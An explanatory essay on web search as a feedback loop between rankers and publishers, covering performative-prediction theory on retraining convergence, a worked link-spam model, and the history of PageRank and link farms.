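# Search ranking and web spam: what the record shows about systems that change their own training data

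## How does a search engine change the data it learns from?

A web search engine stores information about a large share of the pages on the web and answers each query with a list of pages in order of likely usefulness. It works out that order from measurements of the web, such as the words on a page, the links that point to it and the clicks it receives. A high ranking brings a page visitors and therefore income, so the people who make pages have a reason to change whatever the search engine measures. Over time, the search engine learns from a web that its own earlier rankings helped to shape.

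Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model cannot affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys a young field that drops this assumption and studies models whose deployment changes the data they are later tested and trained on. Web search from 1998 to 2026 is a long real-world case to compare with the theory from that field.

A signal is a measurable property of a page, a site or a user's action that a search engine uses to rank pages. *How search works*, web.dev's guide for people who build websites, gives keywords, titles, links, headings and text as examples. The ranker is the formula or learned model that uses signals to order pages for a query. A publisher is anyone who puts pages on the web and may change them in response to rankings, whether a national newspaper or a one-person shop.

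### Once round the loop

An imaginary shop in Leeds sells reconditioned sewing machines and has one web page. Google's guide to its search engine explains how a page like this gets into the results. There is no central register of web pages, so Google finds them with crawlers, programs that download pages and follow their links to others. A crawler reaches the shop's page through a link on a local sewing club's site, which Google has already crawled. Google then analyses the page, checks whether it duplicates another, and may store it in the index, the database from which all results come.

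Much of what outsiders know about the next step comes from an antitrust case in which Google's staff had to testify. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in its remedies opinion that Google starts with raw signals, such as the number of clicks on a page. Google combines these into further signals, and then into a few top-level signals, including measures of a page's quality and popularity. It uses the top-level signals to calculate the final score. Suppose the shop's score ranks it ninth for the query "reconditioned sewing machine".

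Say that ninth place brings the shop 40 visitors a month and second place would bring 600. If one visitor in fifty buys, and each sale leaves £50 of profit, ninth place is worth about £40 a month and second place about £600. The owner could sensibly spend up to £560 a month on moving up. Google sells advertisements but doesn't accept payment for a higher rank, so to improve the shop's ranking, the owner has to spend the money on things that the ranker measures.

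The owner puts the words that customers search for into the page's title, writes a guide to choosing a machine, and asks a few sewing blogs to link to it. A rival pays thirty websites for links and generates a nearly identical page for each of 200 towns. On its next visit, the crawler collects different words, more links and 200 extra pages. Google's engineers, or a learning program, use this new material to revise the ranker. The order of results changes, both shops look up their new positions, and the process repeats.

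Past rankings have some influence on which data a search engine gathers, even before any publisher responds to them. Quality and popularity signals, the court found, help determine how often Google crawls a page, as does a spam score that Google computes for it. If the sewing-machine page rises in the rankings and becomes popular, Google will probably crawl it more often, while the index may keep an old version of a page that falls.

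### What counts as training data

Engineers set early rankers largely by hand, and many signals still depend on their choices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes a trial document on this "hand crafting," in which Google uses S-shaped curves to turn a raw measurement into a score and works out where the thresholds should lie. Later rankers learned much more of this from examples. Google's RankEmbed, for instance, is a deep-learning model trained on search logs and on scores that human raters gave to results. The change was gradual and remains incomplete. According to a trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice, Google got better outcomes by combining machine-learned signals with traditional ones than it would have by replacing the traditional ones all at once.

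The feedback loop works in much the same way whether engineers tune a ranker by hand or a program trains it. An engineer who notices that pages stuffed with repeated words are ranking high, and lowers the weight on word counts, has fitted the ranker to data as a training program would, only more slowly and with more judgement. "Training data" therefore has to include any data that people or programs use to set or revise a ranker.

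The data a search engine learns from includes the results of tests. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 4,781 launches of changes to its search engine in 2023, about thirteen a day. Before a launch, Google may show the change to a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compare what they click on, how many queries they abandon and how long they take to choose a result. It ran 16,871 of these live experiments that year. Even a ranker with no learned parts would depend on users' behaviour if engineers chose its settings this way.

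### Four kinds of data that the loop can alter

Signals that come from the page are the easiest part of the data to change. The owner of the sewing-machine shop can rewrite a title in a minute at no cost. Links take more effort, since somebody else has to place them, but they are for sale. Publishers can also influence measures more sophisticated than word counts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than user data. It named as a key input PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the links that publishers make to it.

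The stock of pages available to rank is nearly as easy to alter. The rival's 200 town pages exist only because a ranker might reward them. Testimony in the antitrust case described many of the pages that Google crawls as spam or duplicates, and Google tries to keep pages without value out of its index. The loop can also keep useful pages from being written. If the Leeds owner had planned a careful article on repairing treadle machines but saw that such articles never rank, the owner might not write it. Filtering can't recover an unwritten article, and the data would not show that it was missing.

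Logs of user behaviour are harder for a publisher to alter, because users produce them and the search company keeps them. Google's log, called Glue, records the query, the searcher's location and device, the results shown, and the searcher's clicks, hovers and time spent. One component, Navboost, is in effect a giant table of the web results people clicked for each query. A publisher can still influence this table from outside, either honestly, by writing a more inviting title, or dishonestly, by hiring people or running programs to click. According to the exhibit from the US Department of Justice, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor measure of what serves the user.

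Publishers have little influence over human judgements. Search companies pay raters to assess results against written guidelines, and the shop owner cannot know whether a rater will ever look at the page. In one common test, Google says, a rater compares the current results side by side with those of a proposed version. Google adds that ratings do not directly affect how a page or site appears. That can be true even though RankEmbed's training data include raters' scores, because a poor rating does not push down the page that received it, but a model trained on many ratings will learn to score other pages somewhat as the raters did.

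The search engine influences even these judgements. Raters assess pages that a ranker has already selected, so they seldom see the pages it ranked low. Google also publishes its rater guidelines, so a publisher who learns that raters look for expertise can add an impressive author biography. A rater with only a few minutes may not find out whether the author has that expertise. Still, fooling a person who is looking for quality is generally harder than repeating a keyword, so ratings are a useful check on the other data.

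### Gaming, honest work and ordinary behaviour

Much of the change happens without anyone trying to mislead. People tend to click what a search engine shows them first, so the top page collects clicks partly because of its position. If the ranker treats those clicks as evidence that the page is good, it will confirm its own earlier choice. Some changes of this kind improve the data and help searchers. Google's popularity, for example, improves its data on local businesses. Witnesses in the antitrust case said that these businesses have more incentive to send details such as opening hours to Google than to its competitors, because Google has the most users and is more likely to send them customers.

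Search engine optimisation (SEO) is anything done to raise a page's ranking, honest or not. Web spam is the part of SEO that involves making pages, links or clicks to raise a ranking without making the page more useful. The Leeds owner's buying guide is SEO that helps customers. Almost anyone would call the rival's town pages spam. Under Google's current spam policies, they would count as "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a machine writes them.

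Many cases fall in between. If the owner sends a blogger a free sewing machine in return for a review with a link, Google's policies list the exchange as link spam. The same review is acceptable if the page's code marks the link as "sponsored" or "nofollow", so that it passes no ranking credit. A reader of the blog would notice no difference. The distinction here depends on how the link affects the ranker's data, not on how useful the review is.

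Other Google definitions of spam depend on the publisher's purpose, which nobody can observe directly, and publishers with money at stake dispute Google's judgment of theirs. The sharpest recent dispute concerns pages that an outside company places on an established site, such as a newspaper's coupon section, where they benefit from the newspaper's good standing with the ranker. Google introduced a policy against this practice, which it calls "parasite SEO", in March 2024. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reports that publishers replied that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for a news organisation, and that a human reviewer's penalty could remove a publisher from search almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025.

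On 30 August 2026 Google stopped applying these manual penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area, which is the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. This was only a partial repeal, because Google's current policies still allow it to treat such a section as separate from the rest of the site for European searchers, so that the section ranks on its own merits. *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". The penalties continue outside the area, so the same coupon page can be penalised for a searcher in Chicago but not for one in Paris.

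Any count of "spam" depends on who defined the term and when. Google's reviewers use a list of considerations, such as whether the design matches the host site and whether anyone takes editorial responsibility, but under the policy none of them is necessary or sufficient.

### What the record can and cannot show

Search ranking is one of the longest-running public examples of a feedback loop between a learning system and the people it affects. Publishers have had decades to adapt, and they usually have more money at stake than participants in a laboratory study. Search companies have also announced many ranking updates, which are changes to a ranker or its spam filters. When an update's date is known, researchers can compare the web before and after it. Over many updates, they can see whether a tactic died out or came back in another form.

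The weaknesses are still serious. Rankers are secret, partly because of the loop itself, since a publisher who knew the exact formula could tailor pages to it. When the District Court ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain index data, including each page's spam score, Google objected. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) reports an affidavit against the disclosures from Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search. Search Engine Journal summarises the concern that leaked spam scores could bring more spam and help outsiders reverse engineer the ranking systems. The concern is plausible, but Google also has a commercial reason not to help its rivals. Whatever the motive, if the sewing-machine page falls from second place to eighth, outside researchers cannot tell whether Google changed the ranker or six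 competitors improved their pages.

There is also no control group, because there is no second web where publishers never had a search engine to optimize for. Google's live experiments measure how searchers react to a change by comparing users who see it with users who do not. They cannot isolate most of the publishers' reaction, because publishers all work on the same web and mostly react after the full launch, when no untouched group remains. Europe's exemption from manual penalties seems closer to a control, since it puts searchers in different regions under different rules, but it does not separate publishers in the same way. A newspaper usually publishes one coupon page for both audiences, so its decision to keep or drop the page will reflect income from both.

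Many of the figures come from the companies themselves. Google's count of 4,781 launches does not separate ranking changes from others, such as changes to the look of the results page, so it cannot show how often Google revised its ranker. The size of the crawl is also uncertain. Google refers to billions of pages in its public guide, while Reid referred to trillions in testimony. The two figures may measure different things.

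Sworn evidence from the antitrust case is better, but lawyers gathered it to settle a question about competition and asked little about how publishers respond to rankings. It is also incomplete. The public version of the opinion omits the percentage of 70 days of search logs used to train RankEmbed. Two exhibits suggested that the popularity signal uses links and data on visits made with Google's Chrome browser, but no witness explained how Google combines them, and the court declined to order disclosure "based on an uncertain record".

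## What does theory say about retraining on data the model has changed?

Suppose a search company fits a ranker to today's web, deploys it, waits for publishers and users to respond, and fits a new ranker to the changed web. If the company keeps doing this, its rankers may settle, swing back and forth or drift without limit. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the rankers are certain to settle. The paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed.

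### Definitions

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, such as a ranker's weights on links and words. A data point z might be one page's signals and a rating of how useful the page is. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number that grows as the model's prediction for z gets worse. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss on a fixed dataset.

In performative prediction, the data depend on the model's parameters, θ. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that appears once somebody deploys that model. Nobody could write down D for a search engine, because it would have to describe how every publisher and user responds to every possible ranker. The company can only deploy a ranker and collect the data that follow.

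The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it induces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that θ induces. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore produces the same model.

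A stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the model's prediction. Suppose the coin's lean is 0.2 plus a fifth of the lean the model predicts. The stable prediction is 0.25, since 0.2 plus a fifth of 0.25 is 0.25. The optimal prediction is about 0.33. It overstates the lean, but it also makes the coin more lopsided, and the coin becomes easier to predict by more than enough to offset the error.

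The basic theory assumes that the same model always induces the same data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment therefore reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. But on the real web, links that a shop bought to rank higher under one ranker are still there when the next one arrives. The theorems below mostly describe a simpler web that responds fully to each ranker, with no lasting effects from the previous one.

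### When retraining settles

Repeated retraining means choosing each new model to minimize average loss on the data that the previous model induced. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues places three conditions on this process, each with a numerical parameter.

The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, so that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce may be at most ε × d apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the points of one must be moved to turn it into the other.

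The loss must be γ-strongly convex, meaning that for every data point, a graph of the loss against the parameters is a bowl that curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. Such a bowl has one lowest point, and tilting the bowl slightly cannot move that point far.

Finally, the loss must be β-jointly smooth, which means its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in either the parameters or the data. This rules out kinks, where the slope jumps.

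If ε is below γ/β, there is only one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Later papers write the condition as ρ < 1, where ρ = εβ/γ.

The proof compares two companies whose starting models are a distance d apart. By sensitivity, their data are at most εd apart. Each company then retrains on its own data. The second company's new model sits at the bottom of its bowl, so the average slope there is zero on the second company's data. (The full proof also covers a lowest point at the edge of the permitted range.) By smoothness, the slope at that same point is at most βεd on the first company's data. The first company's bowl has curvature of at least γ, so its bottom is at most βεd/γ from that point, which means the two new models are at most ρd apart.

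If ρ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two companies closer together. Such a process is called a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leads to a single resting point. After t rounds, the distance to that point is at most ρ^t times the original distance. Ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold when ρ = 0.5, but it can take 45 rounds to cut it tenfold when ρ = 0.95. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that this rate is the best possible without further assumptions, because retraining is that slow on some problems.

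Perdomo and colleagues also ran simulations with 18,357 records from a credit-scoring data set. Their simulated loan applicants could alter three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, and shifted each in proportion to the model's weight on it. In a smaller version with two features, the models converged when applicants responded weakly and swung back and forth when applicants responded strongly.

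Strong convexity is a hard requirement for modern rankers to meet, because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) removes this requirement by assuming that a model affects the data only through its predictions. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of common losses such as squared error. But the result needs a stricter sensitivity condition, under which every model must induce the same range of possible data points and can change only their proportions. A new ranker that led spammers to invent a new kind of page would break this condition.

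### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs all three conditions, with a small counterexample for each.

To see the effect of strong feedback, suppose the model is a single number θ that forecasts an outcome y, with squared loss (y − θ)². The outcome is always 1 + εθ, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For this loss β equals γ, so ρ equals ε. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the forecasts run 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. With ε = 1 they run 0, 1, 2, 3 and grow without limit, and no stable forecast exists. With ε = 2 they run 0, 1, 3, 7, moving away from the stable forecast at −1.

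Without strong convexity, even the weakest feedback can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ changes the data so that y = εθ. If y is slightly positive, the best θ is −1. Deploying that makes y negative, so the best θ becomes 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 even if ε is one millionth, because the loss is a straight line in θ and its lowest point moves to the other end whenever the slope changes sign.

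Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has a kink. Perdomo and colleagues add a parabola to a kinked function, which makes the loss strongly convex but not smooth. Retraining then moves the model's parameter back and forth between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 when ε is 0.1.

Their Example 3.4 drops the sensitivity condition altogether. A model forecasts y with a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is below ½, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, although ½ is performatively optimal.

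Such sudden jumps are common wherever people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice" and cite studies of medicine, education and online search. Ranking has a cut-off between every pair of neighbouring results. A tiny change in the weight on links can put one sewing-machine shop above another, and the new position brings hundreds of visitors and a new budget for SEO. Over millions of pages, these jumps may average out to a smooth response. But the theorem requires a numerical limit on ε, and outsiders do not have the data to estimate one.

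### A worked example: the weight on links

A model of link spam with one parameter shows both convergence and its failure. Let y be a page's quality, measured relative to the average page and scaled to have variance 1. Human raters supply y for a sample of pages. For all other pages, the ranker estimates quality as θx, where x is the page's links, also measured relative to the average, and θ is the weight on links. Links follow the rule

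x = y + aθu

The y represents links that good pages attract honestly, and the rest is spam. Here u is random noise with variance 1, unrelated to quality, and a is the strength of spam. Spam is multiplied by θ because publishers buy more links when links count more in the ranking.

The company now retrains by least squares on the latest data, which means that it picks the weight with the smallest average squared error. The new weight is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

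θ′ = 1 / (1 + a²θ²)

If a = 1 and the first weight is 1, spam contributes as much to the variation in links as quality does, so the company halves the weight to 0.5. Publishers then buy fewer links, which makes the remaining links more informative, and the company raises the weight to 0.8. The next weights are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the swings keep shrinking as the weight settles at about 0.682.

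With a = 3 the swings persist. The weights run 1, 0.1, 0.92, 0.12, 0.89 and end up alternating between 0.873 and 0.127. In one round the company trusts links and gets a lot of spam. In the next it almost ignores links, so the spammers give up, and the company then trusts links again because the new data are clean.

The boundary between the two patterns is at a = 2. A higher weight in one round always leads to a lower one in the next, so the process must either converge or end in a two-round cycle. If a cycle alternates between weights p and q, then p(1 + a²q²) = 1 and q(1 + a²p²) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a²pq = 1, and substituting this into either gives p + q = 1. Two different numbers that add up to 1 have a product below ¼, so 1/a² must be below ¼, and a cycle is possible only if a is above 2.

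The example also shows the contraction condition. Near the resting weight, each round multiplies a small error by −2(1 − θ). This factor is about −0.64 when a = 1, so errors shrink and change sign, and about −1.19 when a = 3, so they grow. The example illustrates the mechanism of Theorem 3.5 but does not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. The loss (y − θx)² is flat for a page with x = 0, so it is not strongly convex at every data point, and its slope has no fixed limit β if x can be arbitrarily large.

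A weight of θ has an average loss of (1 − θ)² + a²θ⁴ on its own data, where the first term comes from underrating quality and the second from letting spam through. With a = 3, the weight of 0.873 has a loss of 5.24 and the weight of 0.127 has a loss of 0.76, so the cycle's average loss is 3. A company that ignored links and rated every page as average would have a loss of 1.

The company could instead retrain on all the data it has collected, counting each round equally. From the same start, its weights are 1, 0.1, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29, 0.32 and continue to rise slowly towards 0.4045. Each new round is a smaller share of the total, so the company no longer overreacts to the latest one.

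| Policy when a = 3 | Weight on links | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the latest data | alternates between 0.873 and 0.127 | 3 |
| Ignore links | 0 | 1 |
| Best fixed weight in hindsight, on the alternating data | 2/9 | 7/9 |
| Retrain on the whole history | settles near 0.4045 | 0.5955 |

The figure of 7/9 holds only if the spam would have been the same. If the company had used 2/9 throughout, publishers would have bought fewer links and the loss would have been about 0.63. The performatively optimal weight is ⅓, with a loss of 5/9. The example is also simplified, because a ranker with links as its only signal would order pages the same way at any positive weight. The size of θ affects the order only when the ranker combines links with other signals, as real rankers do.

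### Strong feedback makes stable models hard to find

When ρ is above 1, a stable model may exist even though retraining misses it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one always exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters have a limited range. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ slightly exceeds 1, so no method, including retraining, is likely to find one efficiently in general.

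PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding stable models is equally hard, apart from the moderate amount of computation needed to translate one problem into the other.

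Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data, and each deployed model θ induces a single data point, g(θ). The best model for that point is g(θ) itself, so a model is stable precisely when g(θ) = θ. A method for finding stable models could therefore find a fixed point of any continuous function chosen as g. Replacing g with a function that moves θ only a small part of the way towards g(θ) keeps the same fixed points but lowers the sensitivity almost to 1. This is why the hard cases begin so close to the boundary, already appearing by a ρ of about 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001.

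Fast methods still work in a narrow zone just above 1, although plain retraining can fail there. Beyond that zone, Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation. If a company can only try models and observe the result of retraining on each one, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

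These results describe the worst case, which a search company may not face. The link example has only one parameter, so a company could find 0.4045 by trying a weight, checking whether retraining raises or lowers it, and narrowing the range. Publishers also have recognisable goals and costs, so their response to a ranker is not an arbitrary function. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable models are hard to find in the standard setting, where people alter their features to get a better result from a classifier, but suspect that this problem may be easier.

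In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows that retraining can learn the right order of items if the average outcome is a fixed part, such as an item's quality, plus k times the model's own prediction. If a click depends 10% on quality and 90% on where the ranker placed the item, each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the predictions settle on quality. When k is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge, but the company can add a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges if k is below 1 + δ. The predictions are too large or too small, but they put the items in the right order.

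This result depends on k being the same for every page. Suppose one page has a fixed part of 1 and k = 0.2, while a worse page has a fixed part of 0.8 and k = 0.6, perhaps because its searchers click on whatever comes first. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.25 for the better page and 2 for the worse one. Hardt's theory still proves convergence when k varies, but the predictions may no longer rank the pages in the right order. Link spam does not fit the assumption at all, because it changes what a given number of links implies about quality, and the change is not proportional to the weight.

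### Mixing models guarantees a weaker kind of stability

Another way around the difficulty is to look for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. A mixture chooses at random among several models, and it is stable if no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that a large family of ordinary learning methods produces stable mixtures for any distribution map, however strongly or abruptly the data respond to the model.

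The result depends on the idea of regret. In each of T rounds, a company chooses a model, sees the data that follow and suffers a loss. Its regret, Regret(T), is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data, judged in hindsight. A method is "no-regret" if its average regret, Regret(T)/T, shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever data arrive.

In the link example with a = 3, retraining on the latest data has a mean loss of 3, compared with 7/9 for the best fixed weight. The regret stays at about 2.2 per round, so this is not a no-regret method. Retraining on the whole history is called follow-the-leader. It is one of the oldest methods in the field, and it is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex. In the link example, the average loss in each round is strongly convex, even though the loss on a single page is not.

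Farina and Perdomo prove that if a company runs a no-regret method for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random, the mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T. This means that no fixed model beats the mixture's expected loss by more than that margin on the data the mixture induces. For follow-the-leader with a strongly convex loss, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T. For gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is merely convex.

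The proof compares the company's models with any fixed rival. In each round the company commits to a model, and then a data point arrives from the distribution that model induces. The gap between model and rival on that one point may differ from their average gap on the whole distribution, but the expected difference is zero given everything that happened before. These differences form what is called a martingale difference sequence. Once they average out, only the gap on the observed data remains, and that is at most the regret. The argument doesn't use the distribution map, because no-regret methods already guard against an opponent who sees the model before picking the worst possible data.

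In the self-defeating forecast of Example 3.4, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Retraining on the whole history makes the forecast the average of all past outcomes, which approaches ½. Although no single forecast is stable, the mixture of past forecasts comes arbitrarily close to stability.

A method that needs thousands of rounds would be of little use to a company that can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a procedure that produces a mixture of models. The number of deployments it needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters and the logarithm of the accuracy required, apart from smaller factors. They also show that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. The procedure requires a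 convex loss. With a certain non-convex loss, every possible mixture misses stability by at least ¼, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to deep-learning rankers such as Google's RankEmbed.

Stability is also a weak guarantee. The models in a stable mixture may keep changing from round to round, so a shop could still see its ranking rise and fall. A stable mixture can also perform badly, because each rival is judged on data the mixture produced, not on the data the rival would have produced if the company had deployed it. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst-case examples in which stable solutions have the highest performative risk.

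The theorem also assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn from the mixture. That is reasonable for a school that draws a model and applies it to one pupil, but publishers cannot rebuild their sites for every query. If a search company switched at random between weights of 0.873 and 0.127, publishers would probably respond to the average weight of 0.5. In the link example with a = 3, the variance of the spam would then be 2.25. The definition of a stable mixture would instead use 3.5, the average of the variances if publishers responded to each weight separately, so the mixture would be evaluated on different spam from what publishers had produced.

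## What happened to hyperlinks once rankings depended on them?

In the link example, honest links carry information about quality, and publishers buy more links when links count for more. Google's first ranker was a real-world test of both ideas. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described a prototype that covered 24 million pages and scored each one by the links pointing to it.

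In their 1998 paper on Google, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page reported that publishers were already abusing any text that readers could not see, and that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. They wanted a signal that publishers couldn't simply write into their own pages, and links from other people's sites looked safer. They reasoned that Yahoo's home page, for example, would probably not link to a page that was poor or broken.

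### PageRank

PageRank, the score they gave each page, is more than a count of links. Each page shares its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth more if it comes from an important page with few other links. In the notation of later papers, the score of page A is

p(A) = (1 − c)/N + c × [p(T₁)/L(T₁) + … + p(Tₙ)/L(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, L(T) is the number of links on page T, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. (Brin and Page left out the division by N, which makes every score N times larger but does not affect the order.)

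The definition is circular, since each page's score depends on the scores of others. A computer handles this by starting with rough scores and repeating the calculation until the scores stop changing. This took a few hours for 26 million pages on an ordinary workstation.

Brin and Page explained the scores with an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. With c = 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps 15% of the time. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there. On a web of N pages, even a page that nobody links to gets 0.15/N from the jumps, and the average score is 1/N if every page links to at least one other.

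Brin and Page wrote that one form of PageRank could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". In that form, the bored surfer always jumps to one chosen page or to a chosen group of pages. Brin and Page made no such claim for ordinary PageRank, in which the surfer may jump to any page, including one that a spammer has just made.

### What a link farm earns

Site owners began to organise link exchanges in 1999, before most of them had heard of Google. They were targeting Inktomi, which supplied results to several popular search engines and dropped pages with few incoming links from its main index. Members of an exchange agreed to link to one another. Some accepted links but hid the ones they gave in return, so the organisers had to police their members.

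PageRank made plain link counts less useful to spammers but gave them another way to raise a page's score. Because the surfer jumps to all pages with equal probability, every page receives the same small score from these jumps, whoever made it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) worked out in *Link Spam Alliances* how a spammer can best exploit this. Their link farm has one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and k boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from outside the farm may also contribute an amount of score λ.

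A boosting page's score b consists of its allowance and its share of what the target passes on:

b = (1 − c)/N + cp/k

The target's score p consists of its own allowance, what the k boosting pages pass on, and what arrives from outside:

p = (1 − c)/N + ckb + cλ

Putting the first equation into the second produces a term c²p on the right, because score that leaves the target comes back two clicks later. Solving for p gives

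p = [cλ + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N] / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.85, no outside links and 1,000 boosting pages, the target's score is about 460/N, or 460 times the average. Without the links back to the boosting pages, it would be 128/N. Each boosting page adds the same amount, so another thousand would add about 459/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score.

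The farm's 1,001 pages together hold a score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but their links concentrate 46% of it on the target. The main limit on a spammer is the cost of making the pages, registering domains and paying for hosting.

Two spammers can both score higher by cooperating. If each has 1,000 boosting pages, they can remove their targets' links back to those pages and link the two targets to each other instead. Each target then scores 851/N rather than 460/N, because the targets no longer pass score to boosting pages that nobody needs to find.

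Joining a larger alliance of link farms doesn't always benefit every member. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores of the target pages in an alliance of ten farms, each with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages. If each target links only to the next one in a ring, the largest farm's target scores lower than it would alone, so its owner would do better to leave or charge the others for staying. If every target links to all the others, all ten gain, and the smallest farm's target gains the most.

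### Why spammers wanted links from real pages

The most effective farm is also easy to spot. Programs generate most large farms, so unusually many of their pages have the same number of links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe another test that calculates each site's PageRank twice, first letting the surfer jump to any site and then only to known good sites. A farm with no incoming links from outside loses its entire score in the second calculation.

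They applied this test to 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. It picked out about 25,000 sites, of which roughly 95% were the targets of very large link farms. That percentage is impressive, but it doesn't show how many farms the test missed. The test is also known to fail on targets that get most of their score through links from outside the farm.

Experienced spammers seem to have already moved away from linking their pages to one another. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objected that good link spammers no longer did this and instead got links from as many pages as possible. This was one trade writer's reaction to the paper's introduction, so it is weak evidence of what most spammers did. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also expected spammers to depart from the best link structure to avoid detection,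 even if this lowered their scores somewhat.

Links from real pages gave spammers score as well as camouflage. By the farm formula, outside links that bring in 1/N of score help as much as 1/(1 − c), or about 6.7, boosting pages. Suppose a popular blog post has a score of 100/N and contains 50 links, including one that a spammer left in the comments. Each link passes on 2/N, so the spammer gains as much as from about 13 boosting pages.

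The words in the link also helped, because Google associated a link's text with the page it pointed to. A comment that linked the words "reconditioned sewing machines" to the Leeds rival's site therefore counted as evidence of that site's subject as well as its importance.

Spammers started with guestbooks, where visitors to early websites could leave a message. In 2003 they moved on to blogs, particularly those that ran on the popular program Movable Type. A blogger named Jay Allen wrote a free add-on, MT-Blacklist, to block spam comments. Spammers then wrote tools to get past such filters.

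In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to support the "nofollow" label, which prevents a link from earning ranking credit. Blogging software could add it automatically to every link in a comment. On sites that used the label, spam links that got past a filter no longer earned ranking credit. But automated comments took almost no effort to post, so spammers had little reason to check which sites used it.

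Paying for a link was more reliable than sneaking one into a comment. Google's browser toolbar displayed a rough PageRank for each page, which buyers and sellers could use to set prices. People were selling links on eBay by early 2006, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Manually Nailing Site's PageRank* (2006) relayed forum posts saying that the sellers' displayed scores had dropped. The forum members couldn't tell whether Google had penalised the sellers by hand or a general update had lowered their scores.

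Buyers could not always trust the displayed score either. A year earlier, site owners had often faked it by redirecting a page to a more important one, such as google.com, so that the toolbar showed the important page's score for the redirected page.

### The loss of honest links

PageRank encouraged fake links, but it also gave honest publishers a reason to stop linking to other sites. The most effective link farms have no links to outside pages, and the same arithmetic applies to an ordinary business's website.

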